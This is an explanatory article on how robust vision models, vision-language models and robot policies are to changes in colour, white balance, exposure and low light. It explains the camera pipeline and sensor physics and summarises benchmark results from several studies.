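# Robustness of vision models to changes in colour and lighting

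## How does lighting change the image a model receives?

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that learns from examples to extract information from images. Classifiers name the main object in a picture, and detectors draw boxes around objects such as cars and people. Newer models answer questions about a picture in words or use a camera feed to control a robot arm. The model usually receives an image as a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

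An image's pixel values depend on the objects in front of the camera, the light falling on them and the processing inside the camera. Photos of the same mug taken at noon, under a kitchen bulb and at dusk have quite different pixel values. A model is robust to changes in colour and lighting to the extent that its answers stay correct across them.

### Light, surface and sensor

The light falling on a scene, the illuminant, has a certain power at each wavelength, E(λ). A surface reflects a certain share of that light at each wavelength, R(λ). The sensor sits behind coloured filters, so its red, green and blue channels each respond to some wavelengths more than to others. Call that sensitivity S_k(λ), where k stands for the channel. Rota, Cogo and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction*, give the standard equation as an integral. As a sum over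 small steps of wavelength it reads:

value of channel k = Σ E(λ) × R(λ) × S_k(λ)

At each wavelength, the intensity of the light source is multiplied by the fraction of light the surface reflects. The sensor adds these products into three totals, which don't show how much is due to the light source and how much to the surface.

Engineers often simplify the equation to one multiplication per channel: pixel = surface colour × light colour. Jonathan Barron uses this form in *Convolutional Color Constancy* (2015) but calls it a "severe oversimplification", since it leaves out shading and light that varies across the scene. It also fails under water, because the water absorbs some colours more than others as light travels to the camera. The simplified equation is good enough for a first example.

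A grey wall reflects 40% of the light in every channel, (0.40, 0.40, 0.40), and a blue mug reflects (0.20, 0.30, 0.60). Under a white light of (1, 1, 1), their pixels have these same values. Under an orange lamp of (1.0, 0.6, 0.3), the wall's pixels become (0.40, 0.24, 0.12), which is orange-brown, and the mug's become (0.20, 0.18, 0.18), which is nearly grey.

A photograph alone does not show how much of a pixel's colour comes from the surface and how much from the light. A pixel of (0.40, 0.24, 0.12) could be a grey wall under an orange lamp or an orange-brown wall under a white lamp. Similarly, halving the light and doubling the reflectance leaves the pixel's value unchanged. In his thesis, *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), Mahmoud Afifi makes the general point that infinitely many pairs of a corrected image and a colour cast (a tint over the whole picture) can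 explain any one photograph. The problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. Any method that separates light from surface therefore needs outside knowledge, such as which lamps are common or what colour bananas usually are.

### The von Kries rule

If the colour of the light is known, though, the image can be corrected. The oldest correction goes back to Johannes von Kries, who proposed in the early 1900s that the eye adapts to coloured light by adjusting the sensitivity of each of its three receptor types separately. The camera version divides each channel by the light's value in that channel. For the wall, 0.40/1.0, 0.24/0.6 and 0.12/0.3 all equal 0.40, and the mug returns to (0.20, 0.30, 0.60). Papers often call this a diagonal correction because, written as a 3×3 matrix, it has three gains on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

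The correction recovered both surfaces exactly only because the example used the shortcut. In the full equation the light is inside the sum, so a single gain per channel can be right for one surface and wrong for another. For example, suppose a red channel responds equally to just two wavelengths. An ordinary lamp has a power of 1 at both, while an LED has 2 at the first and 0 at the second. A white surface returns a total of 2 under either lamp, so the rule applies no correction. But a surface that reflects 90% at the first wavelength and 10% at the second returns 1.0 under the ordinary lamp and 1.8 under the LED, and this near doubling of its red value goes uncorrected.

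This is why Rota and colleagues say that channel scaling is guaranteed to correct only neutral colours, the whites and greys. Errors on other colours are small under light with a smooth spectrum, such as daylight or a filament bulb. They are much larger under LED lamps, whose spectra have narrow spikes.

The larger practical difficulty is that automatic white balance, the camera's correction for the colour of the light, has to estimate that colour. A classic method, the grey-world assumption, takes the average colour of the scene to be grey and attributes any departure from grey to the light. If the wall and the mug under the orange lamp each fill half the frame, the average pixel is (0.30, 0.21, 0.15), which implies a light in the proportions 1 : 0.7 : 0.5, whereas the true proportions are 1 : 0.6 : 0.3. The blue of the mug offsets part of the orange of the lamp in the average, so the camera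 corrects too little and the wall comes out at (0.40, 0.34, 0.24), still visibly warm.

Learned estimators do better than simple statistics, but Afifi noted in 2021 that cameras still relied on the latter because networks with millions of parameters were too large to run on them. In a room lit by both a window and a lamp, one set of gains can suit only one of the two lights.

### How well people do

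Cameras correct for the light because people do. Colour constancy is the ability to judge a surface's colour as the same under different illuminants, and people have it to a good but incomplete degree. In the usual test, an observer adjusts a patch under one light until it matches a patch under another, and the experimenter measures how far the match falls from the one that full compensation would give. *Colour constancy failures expected in colourful environments* reports that more than 60 measurements from different laboratories centre on about 0.74, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It also collects evidence that strongly coloured surfaces hold their appearance less well than dull ones. Constancy also varies with the light. *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability*, a study that asked observers to match lights instead of surfaces, concluded that people compensate best for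 bluish daylight. The task affects the result too. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, put the range of laboratory results at 15% to 80%. They then asked people in an office, under five different illuminations, to pick out the colour of a familiar object that was not in the room, and found constancy close to perfect. "Human level" is therefore a loose target for a machine, and a figure for human constancy is hard to interpret without knowing the task used to measure it.

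### From the sensor to the stored file

A model almost always receives an image file that the camera has already processed, usually a JPEG, rather than the sensor's raw values. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence of processing steps, which differs somewhat between manufacturers.

The camera first sets the exposure by choosing a shutter time and an electronic gain. A high gain brightens a dim scene but also amplifies the sensor's noise. The processor then subtracts the small signal that the sensor gives in total darkness, scales the values to run from 0 to 1, and corrects the darkening that the lens causes towards the corners. Each sensor pixel sits behind only one colour filter, so the processor estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. Next, for white balance, the processor divides each channel by its estimate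 of the light, which is the von Kries rule again.

Next, a 3×3 colour matrix converts the sensor's own red, green and blue values into standard ones. Unlike white balance, it mixes the channels, so the new red depends on the old green and blue as well. The right matrix depends on the light. Rota and colleagues explain that cameras commonly store one matrix for tungsten bulbs and one for daylight, and blend the two according to the light's colour temperature, a single number that runs from orange to blue. Many LEDs have colours that do not fall on this scale. The same team replaced the matrix with a lookup table that adapts to the light's full colour, and cut the colour error by up to 20% compared with existing methods. Some of the colour error in an ordinary photograph would therefore remain even if the camera estimated the light correctly.

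Up to this point, the values are proportional to the light in the scene. The later steps deliberately change this to make the picture attractive. The camera applies a picture style such as "vivid" or "portrait", usually with a large table that maps each colour to another. Makers even tune the same model differently by region, and Delbracio and colleagues report that cameras for Asia and South America often have a slightly more vivid look. A tone curve then compresses the sensor's wide range of brightness into the 256 levels of an ordinary file, often adding contrast. In newer designs such as *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025), part of this curve varies across the picture, so equal sensor values can produce different final values. Finally, gamma encoding applies a curve close to raising each value to the power 1/2.2, which assigns more of the levels to dark tones, where the eye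 is more sensitive.

None of this is designed with models in mind. *RAW-Adapter* (2025), a method for feeding sensor data to vision models more directly, also notes that many of the camera's operations are meant to make pictures look good rather than to help machine vision perform well.

### Why a wrong white balance is hard to undo

It would be convenient if a tinted photograph needed only the von Kries rule, applied a little late. The wall and the mug show why that fails. Leave them under the orange lamp, and let the camera make a mistake by staying on its daylight setting, so that all three gains are 1. Then send the values through a simple made-up camera. Its colour matrix is:

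- new red = 1.5 × red − 0.4 × green − 0.1 × blue
- new green = −0.2 × red + 1.4 × green − 0.2 × blue
- new blue = −0.4 × green + 1.4 × blue

Next come a gamma curve, x^(1/2.2), and an S-shaped tone curve, 3x² − 2x³, which adds contrast. Multiplying by 255 gives the stored values.

| Stage (red, green, blue) | Grey wall | Blue mug |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor values under the orange lamp | 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.18 |
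| Stored file, correct white balance | 186, 186, 186 | 83, 144, 242 |
| Stored file, daylight setting by mistake | 208, 133, 56 | 124, 110, 112 |
| Mistaken file, rescaled to make the wall grey | 186, 186, 186 | 111, 154, 372 |

The last row uses the best possible gains for the wall, which correct the wall but not the mug. The mug's red value is a third too high, and its blue value of 372 is far above the maximum of 255, so the software has to clip it. If the sensor values were still available, dividing them by (1.0, 0.6, 0.3) and repeating the camera's steps would reproduce the second row exactly.

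Separate gains for each colour channel still work after a pure gamma curve, although people often blame the curve for preventing this. The curve turns a gain of g into a gain of g^(1/2.2), so a different set of gains after the curve has the same effect as the original set before it. Gains are no longer enough after the colour matrix, which mixes the channels, or after the tone curve, which stretches some levels more than others. Clipping does the most damage. If a long exposure pushes two bright pixels to 1.2 and 1.5, the camera stores both as 1.0, and no later processing can recover the difference. *BurstGP* (2026), a method that merges a burst of frames into one sharper picture, has to run the camera's steps backwards, and its calculation becomes unstable in these saturated regions unless it takes special precautions.

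Real photographs behave like the toy example. *When Color Constancy Goes Wrong* (Afifi, Price and colleagues) shows a photograph with bad white balance containing two neutral objects, a white bridge stored as (170, 201, 254) and a grey patch on a colour chart stored as (76, 115, 185). Scaling the channels to make the bridge neutral leaves the patch blue, at (90, 115, 146). Scaling them to make the patch neutral turns the bridge orange, at (255, 201, 158). Because both objects are colourless, a single set of channel gains applied to the sensor values would have corrected both.

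They also measured the error left by channel scaling on 62,535 renderings of photographs from several cameras. For each one they took the reference white from a colour chart in the scene, so they did not have to estimate the light. The average colour error was still 4.69, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible. Undoing a standard gamma curve first, as some software manuals recommend, reduced the error only to 4.59. Such a small improvement is roughly what we would expect from the argument above, since the gamma was not the main obstacle. On a second set of 2,881 images, from four phones and one further camera, the error was 8.53 without this step and 8.15 with it.

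Someone who knew every processing step inside a particular camera could reverse most of them, but that takes laborious calibration for each camera model and setting. In some cases, Afifi, Price and colleagues could produce more than 25 versions of a single sensor image by changing only the white-balance setting and picture style. A photograph from the web seldom comes with a record detailed enough to reverse the processing.

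### What web photographs leave out

Most large collections of training images come from the web, where pictures have passed through several processing steps that remove unusual light. Automatic exposure brightens dark scenes and darkens bright ones, and automatic white balance shifts orange and blue scenes towards neutral. According to *SEE* (2025), a study of brightness correction, a well-exposed image has an average pixel value between 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an image without a colour cast has about the same average value in all three colour channels.

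People also choose which pictures to keep. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, argue that users often discard pictures with strong colour casts, so online collections consist mostly of correctly balanced ones, a bias that dataset makers seldom acknowledge. They base this on how people use cameras rather than on a count, but it is hard to doubt. The web has pictures of sunsets, concerts and candlelit dinners, but few of ordinary things in the wrong colours, such as a blue-tinted dog or a kitchen that the camera rendered deep orange. Nobody deletes the bad frames from a security camera or a robot, so these systems have to act on whatever images they receive.

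### Distribution shift, invariance and equivariance

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. For example, a detector trained on daylight street scenes faces a shift when it is used in a car park lit by yellow sodium lamps. A shift can also occur when the lighting stays the same. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) created shifts by sending the same raw microscope and drone images through twelve different processing pipelines. A new phone or a software update can have a similar effect.

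Invariance means that a model's output stays the same when its input changes in a given way. In symbols, f(T(x)) = f(x), where x is the image, T the change and f the model. A classifier that answers "mug" under both a white lamp and an orange one is invariant to that change of light, at least for that picture. A model could be invariant to lighting by estimating the light and correcting for it, or by ignoring colour altogether, but a model that ignores colour would be of little use for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones.

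Equivariance means that a model's internal features change in a known, matching way when the input changes: f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change in the features. Barron's method relies on a simple case, the natural logarithm of green divided by red at each pixel. Under the white light this is 0 for the wall and 0.41 for the mug. Under the orange lamp it is −0.51 for the wall and −0.11 for the mug. Both values shift by −0.51 (allowing for rounding), and the value for every other surface in the scene would too, because the logarithm turns multiplication by the light into the addition of a constant. The feature is equivariant because it keeps the information about the lamp, as a shift that is easy to find and subtract. The difference between wall and mug is invariant, at 0.41 under either light. This holds for the simplified model of the sensor values, but in a stored file the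 camera's later steps have changed the values, so the shift is no longer constant.

Researchers score robustness in two ways, which can rank models in opposite orders. Absolute accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right under the changed light, and the drop is the difference between that share and its score on normal images. Suppose an orange cast lowers one classifier's accuracy from 90% to 78% and another's from 60% to 56%. The second has the smaller drop, 4 percentage points against 12, but the first is the better choice under orange light because it is still right more often. Afifi and Brown report drops of 10.2 to 11.2 points for six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. AlexNet, a network from 2012, lost 11.2 points, and the later ResNet-101 lost 10.9. The two have similar drops, although ResNet-101 is right far more often with or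 without the cast.

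## How much do models lose when colour or lighting changes?

Wrong white balance lowered the accuracy of Afifi and Brown's classifiers by about ten percentage points, but other changes in colour and lighting have caused losses ranging from zero to more than seventy points. Researchers measure these losses by keeping the scene fixed and changing only its colours, its lighting or the camera's settings.

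### Strong colour casts

Early robustness benchmarks concentrated on noise, blur and weather. *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (De and Pedersen, 2021) tested colour by itself, using 15 altered versions of each of 49,101 ImageNet photographs. Six versions were colour casts, made by setting one or two of the three colour channels to zero. Removing only the blue channel, for example, turns a picture yellow. Another version was in greyscale. Others limited the picture to 64 colours or to the narrow range that newspaper ink can reproduce. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three networks from different years.

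| Version of the image | AlexNet (2012) | ResNet (2015) | EfficientNet-B7 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.7 | 78.3 | 84.8 |
| 64 colours | 54.7 | 76.5 | 82.9 |
| Newspaper colours | 38.4 | 71.6 | 81.3 |
| Grey | 32.6 | 67.4 | 79.7 |
| Yellow cast (no blue channel) | 23.3 | 67.0 | 81.9 |
| Red cast (red channel only) | 4.4 | 43.3 | 71.6 |
| Blue cast (blue channel only) | 0.9 | 18.6 | 61.6 |

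Changing the colours hurt ResNet far more than removing them. It lost 59.7 points on images that kept only the blue channel and 10.9 on greyscale images, although both versions preserve the objects' outlines. The networks mostly labelled the blue images as night scenes or as jellyfish and other underwater things, which are the kinds of web photograph where blue dominates. Some of the loss may also come from darkness, since an image with two empty channels is much dimmer than the original.

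Larger and better-trained networks usually lost less. In the EfficientNet family, accuracy under the blue cast rose from 18.0% for the smallest model to 61.6% for the largest, though not steadily, as the second largest reached only 36.6%. Noisy student training, in which a network also learns from extra photographs labelled by another network, raised the smallest model's accuracy to 31.2%. An ordinary lamp never removes two colour channels completely, as these extreme casts do, so it would reduce accuracy much less.

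### Coloured lamps on rendered objects

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, changed the light in the scene instead of editing the finished image. They rendered 3D models of 54 kinds of object, 50 of each kind, in front of photographic backgrounds. Starting from each object's usual setting, they changed its pose, size, position or background, or varied the hue of the spotlight across 101 evenly spaced values.

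One study trained eleven pretrained networks to recognise 54 classes using only objects in their usual setting, then tested them on new objects. The training either fitted only a final layer on top of the frozen network (linear evaluation) or updated the whole network (fine-tuning). Changing the lamp's colour lowered accuracy by an average of 2.1 points with linear evaluation and 3.2 with fine-tuning. Changing the pose lowered it by 42.0 and 50.0 points, and changes in background and size each lowered it by between 20 and 27 points.

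Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how easily software can imitate each change. Multiplying a photograph's colour channels roughly imitates the effect of a coloured lamp, and many training recipes include colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of images. Simulating a view of the back of a chair requires a 3D model of the chair.

Some of Ibrahim and colleagues' results for single networks fit this explanation well. SimCLR learns by matching differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph. After fine-tuning, it lost only 0.7 points when the lamp's colour changed, but it lost 56.4 points when the pose changed, more than any other network. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and its standard recipe crops the training images without altering their colours. It lost 14.6 points when the lamp's colour changed, far more than any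 other network. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this loss to MAE's task, because a network has to keep track of the light's colour to redraw a picture correctly, but the lack of colour changes in its training could also explain it.

CLIP's tolerance is harder to explain by colour jitter, because its original training also used cropping as the only alteration. It learned to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs, and it lost only 2.0 points after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, when it classified each image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a chair", its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.3% under the coloured lamp. A version trained on two billion pairs scored 31.9% with or without the lamp. Colour jitter may produce this tolerance, but training on a very large and varied collection of photographs seems to produce it too.

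Pretrained networks can also easily lose this tolerance when they are trained on new examples in which lamp colour varies for only some objects. In further experiments, some of the training objects appeared under many lamp colours and the rest only under the usual one. The loss from lamp colour was about 2 points when the lamp varied for none of the objects, but nearly 40 when it varied for 5% of them. It became small again only once the lamp varied for about half. When the lamp varied for half of the classes, the gap between those classes and the others averaged 49.7 points. A shortcut would explain this. If only chairs and mugs ever appear under green light during training, a network can learn to treat green light as a reason to answer "chair" or "mug".

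### Real photographs with changed light and exposure

Tests that use rendered lamps or edited files leave out the camera. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) included it in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* by photographing a screen. They displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes in a dark room with two ceiling lamps, which they switched on and off. They also varied the camera's ISO (the sensor's electronic gain), shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening). Under each lighting condition, they photographed half of the pictures, intended for tuning models, with 64 combinations of camera settings, and the other half, intended for testing, with 27. They also took five shots of every picture with automatic exposure under each condition. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

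| Model | Original files | Automatic exposure | Average of all manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

ResNet-50 lost 54 points of accuracy with automatic exposure, and the ceiling lamps had little effect on that loss. Its accuracy was 34.4% with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off, and across four models the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points. At some fixed manual settings, though, they changed it by up to 18.2 points. Most of ResNet-50's loss must come from the camera's automatic exposure rather than from the screen and lens, because with the best setting the network came within about six points of its accuracy on the original files.

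Camera makers design automatic exposure to please people, but the networks did best with different settings. Some photographs taken with the best settings were so pale that a person would struggle to make out the subject, while some taken with the worst settings were easier for a person to make out. The choice of setting could matter more than the choice of model. EfficientNet-B0, which has 5 million parameters, scored 83.8% with the best setting, while OpenCLIP-h, an open version of CLIP with 632 million parameters, scored 79.1% with automatic exposure.

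That comparison gives an upper limit on what camera control could achieve here. Baek and colleagues picked the best setting by its accuracy on the test photographs themselves, and the screen's brightness stayed constant, so one setting could suit every picture. On a car, the camera's settings have to be chosen before each shot, in changing light. The group later worked on this problem with the dataset ImageNet-ES Diverse and a system for automatic camera control.

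They also examined whether robustness to faults added by software carries over to real photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and tested each version on ImageNet-ES and on ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark that adds noise, blur, fog and similar faults to ImageNet files. Training with basic alterations such as colour jitter gave 51.7% on ImageNet-C and 50.4% on ImageNet-ES. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that distort training images much more heavily, raised the ImageNet-C score to 57.4% but lowered the ImageNet-ES score to 49.1%. Replacing half of the ordinary training pictures with ImageNet-ES photographs, without any colour alterations, raised the ImageNet-ES score from 49.6% to 55.8% and barely changed the ImageNet-C score.

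The gain on synthetic damage did not transfer in this test, but the test used only 1,000 original pictures. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with the same two methods on a much larger scale did better on ImageNet-ES, scoring 61.4% across the manual settings against 50.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. It was also trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection more than ten times the size, so its advantage could come from the data or the methods.

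Baek and colleagues acknowledge a further drawback of photographing a screen. Because a screen makes its own light, the ceiling lamps cannot change the colours of the objects shown on it or throw shadows behind them, as they would with a real mug on a table. ImageNet-ES therefore mainly tests exposure and provides little evidence about coloured light.

### Foundation models and vision-language models

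A foundation model is a large network trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks. It turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a simpler program can use to name the object or estimate distances. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested four CLIP models and two from the DINOv2 family with nine common edits, each at five strengths. They first measured how far the embeddings moved, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of an image. Under every edit, embeddings from models with the newer transformer design moved less than those from ResNets of similar size. Embeddings from larger DINOv2 models moved less than those from smaller ones, while those from larger CLIP models generally moved more.

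Liu and colleagues then measured accuracy on ImageNet for one model from each family. Reducing contrast to 30–70% of normal lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for CLIP and 0.2 for DINOv2. Changing the brightness lowered it by 2.1 and 0.9 points. Most of the other edits did more harm. JPEG compression reduced accuracy by 3.3 and 2.0 points, simulated frost by 7.0 and 3.0, and a blur like that of frosted glass by 9.4 and 3.7. When DINOv2 estimated distances in photographs of rooms, its error was 0.35 on normal images, 0.36 after brightness changes and 0.47 under frost. They conclude that foundation models are generally not robust to common edits. Their results support this much better for blur and frost than for brightness and contrast, and they did not test colour casts.

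Newer models that answer questions about images show the same pattern as CLIP (2021) and DINOv2 (2023). In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine open vision-language models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The strongest darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture grey and swapping its colour channels each lowered scores by 3.2 points. Of these colour and lighting changes, only inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, caused a large drop, of 10.1 points. Saxena et al. suspect that the models' design is responsible. A transformer cuts the image into small square patches, and a change of colour or brightness preserves the pattern inside each patch, whereas blur breaks it up.

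Exposure errors in real scenes seem harder for models. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on scenes a household robot might face. GPT-5.5 answered 54.4% of the questions correctly when the whole scene was overexposed and 41.8% when all of it was too dark. It did better when only part of the picture was too bright (65.9%) or too dark (53.4%). Gemini 3.1 scored between 44% and 54% in all four conditions. The scenes and questions differ between conditions, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy fell because of lighting. When Wu and colleagues compared some scenes before and after editing, the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, but that comparison pools lighting with awkward materials, viewpoints and arrangements of objects.

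### Robot policies

A robot policy turns camera images into movements, and one mistake can ruin a whole attempt. LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Its four groups of tasks vary the layout, objects, goal and task length. Many vision-language-action models, which are policies that also take a written instruction, now succeed in more than 90% of attempts on LIBERO.

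In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 10,030 altered versions of these tasks, 1,142 of them with different lighting. To change the lighting, they varied the colour of the diffuse light that surfaces scatter evenly, the direction of the light, the strength of shiny highlights, and whether the arm and objects cast shadows. The table shows success rates from their first round of tests, before they removed the tasks that nearly every model could solve.

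| Policy | Normal light | Changed light | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6 | 91.6 | 6.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 9.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 11.3 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 12.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 14.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 95.3 | 68.2 | 27.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 36.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 49.7 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 | 56.9 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 72.1 |

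Fei and colleagues attribute much of this spread to whether a policy receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist as well as from a fixed one. They argue that the wrist camera's close-up view changes less with the light. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses both cameras, lost 11.3 points, while OpenVLA-OFT_w, the same design without the wrist camera, lost 27.1. When they blacked out the fixed camera, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts, but success fell almost to zero when both cameras were blacked out.

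The blackout test shows that the wrist view is enough for many tasks, but not that lighting has no effect on it, since the same lamps light the objects in front of the wrist. The choice of cameras also doesn't explain the largest difference between models. OpenVLA lost 72.1 points and OpenVLA-OFT_w lost 27.1, although both use only the fixed camera. OpenVLA-OFT_w is a retrained version of OpenVLA that predicts its movements in a different way, so the training recipe seems to matter more than the extra camera.

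These scores combine the four lighting factors, so they don't show whether a red lamp does more harm than a missing shadow. A policy may also hold up under new lighting because it repeats a learned path and has less need to see well. Fei and colleagues found that success fell sharply when they moved the target object, which suggests that the policies had partly memorised where to reach. Further training on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes raised the best lighting score only from 92.7% to 94.9%, while the same policy's score under new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

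Tests outside LIBERO suggest that the task matters as well. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tested a real robot under blue, red, pink, green and warm-white lamps, with five attempts per colour for each task. Every method did notably worse on the two tasks that required picking out particular blocks. *LCLA* (2026) tested a system that steers a robot through rooms. The robot reached its goal in 77.1% of attempts under default light, 75.0% under very bright light and 64.6% under very dim light. Success fell almost to zero in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), which optimised spotlights to cause failures; the other two papers did not choose their lights this way.

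### Why the losses differ so much

Much of the variation in losses comes from the strength of the change. In the tests by De and Pedersen, the same ResNet lost 1.5 points to colour noise and 59.7 to the blue cast. Averages can also hide a wide range. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-ES with the lamps on, accuracy was 79.0% with the five best camera settings and 4.5% with the five worst, so the average of 50.2% depends heavily on how many bad settings the researchers included. A low starting score can also make a drop look small. In the before-and-after comparison by Wu and colleagues, the InternVL3.5 models lost only 0.1 points, but they started at 10.0%.

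Tasks differ in how much they depend on colour, or on the image at all. DINOv2 lost 0.9 points on ImageNet when the brightness changed, but 3.3 from the same change on Food101, a set of photographs of dishes. Its loss from reduced contrast was 0.2 points on ImageNet and 2.3 on Food101. Saxena and colleagues also ran their models on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, where the models lost 0.4 points when the images were turned grey and 1.4 when they were inverted. These small losses are weak evidence of robustness, because removing the pictures altogether lowered the models' scores by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

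Training data also has a clear effect, and more variety helps with some changes but not others. Ibrahim and colleagues tested two versions of each of four networks, one pretrained on the usual 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and the other on the 14 million in ImageNet-21k. After fine-tuning, the average loss from lamp colour was 3.0 points for the first group and 1.6 for the second. Among the robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT learned each group of LIBERO tasks separately, while OpenVLA-OFT_m learned all four together. Joint training nearly halved the loss from lighting, from 11.3 points to 6.0, but tripled the loss from new backgrounds, from 4.7 to 14.0.

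Finally, a camera that gets the exposure wrong loses detail to noise or clipping before it saves the file, while software that dims a good picture leaves most of the detail in place. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that digital distortions only partly reflect the conditions a robot encounters in a real room. The largest DINOv2 model was tested both ways. It lost 0.9 points when Liu and colleagues changed the brightness in software, and an average of 15.1 points across the manual camera settings of ImageNet-ES. Those settings also covered a much wider range of exposures, so the use of a real camera explains only part of the difference.

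## How well do models see at night and in low light?

A camera fails to record much of a scene's detail in the dark. Each sensor pixel in effect counts the photons it catches, because each one frees an electron. In dim light these counts are small, so they vary a lot by chance relative to their size.

### What darkness does besides dimming

If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the chance variation, known as shot noise, has a typical size of √N. The camera's electronics add a roughly fixed error, the read noise, each time they read the pixel. With a read noise of r electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is:

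SNR = N / √(N + r²)

Suppose r is 3 and a pixel aimed at a grey wall collects 10,000 electrons in daylight. The noise is about 100 electrons, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 100. With a thousandth of the light and the same shutter time, the pixel collects 10 electrons, the noise is √19, or about 4.4, and the ratio is 2.3. A patch of wall that reflects 20% more light would give 12,000 electrons in daylight, which exceeds the rest of the wall by twenty times the noise. In the dark it would give 12, a difference of less than half the noise, so comparing two pixels could not reveal the patch.

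Turning up the gain does not help much. A thousandfold gain brings the dark pixel back to its normal brightness of 10,000, but with noise of 4,400. Averaging neighbouring pixels helps more, because the mean of 100 pixels has about a tenth of the noise of a single pixel. A model may therefore still make out a wardrobe in a picture that is too noisy to show its handles.

The camera can also keep its shutter open for longer. Ten times the exposure would raise the dark pixel's ratio from 2.3 to 9.6, but anything that moves during the exposure blurs. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres in a hundredth of a second and 1.4 metres in a tenth. For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed the same roads by day and by night. They lowered the camera's rate from ten frames a second to six at night to allow longer exposures, and kept the car to about 9 miles an hour on all runs, partly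 to avoid blur.

Their night scenes also have twelve arrangements of streetlights and other cars' lamps, with streetlights on both sides of the road, on one side or on neither. Different kinds of lamps often have different colours, so white balance cannot correct for all of them at once.

Finally, shadow detail disappears when the camera rounds its values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Lowering the exposure by one stop halves the light. Lowering it by nine stops reduces pure white from 255 to 15 after gamma encoding, which leaves 16 levels for the whole picture.

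### Questions about darkened rooms

In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested how well vision-language models cope with low-light images. They took 3,911 views from 3D scans of 52 homes and darkened each one by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops. A program then generated about 9,400 questions from the labels in the scans. The questions ask what type of room is shown, whether it suits a purpose such as sleeping, whether it contains a certain object, what colour an object is and which object is closest.

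Each darkened view has two versions: one is only dimmed, and the other also has simulated low-light noise. To make the noisy version, Park and colleagues estimated the raw sensor values by reversing the camera's processing. They cut the signal by a factor of 100 to 300, added the shot noise that so little light would produce, and amplified the result back to its original level. They also added read noise, stripes along the sensor's rows and rounding errors, then processed the image again and dimmed it by the chosen number of stops. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

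| Model | Original | 2 stops, noise | 6 stops, noise | 9 stops, noise | 9 stops, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 59.3 | not reported |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 75.7 | 70.3 | 65.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 74.8 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 37.7 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.1 | 68.5 | 61.7 | 42.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9 | 68.5 | 59.5 | 31.5 | 45.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.8 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
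| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.6 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 39.3 | 47.1 |

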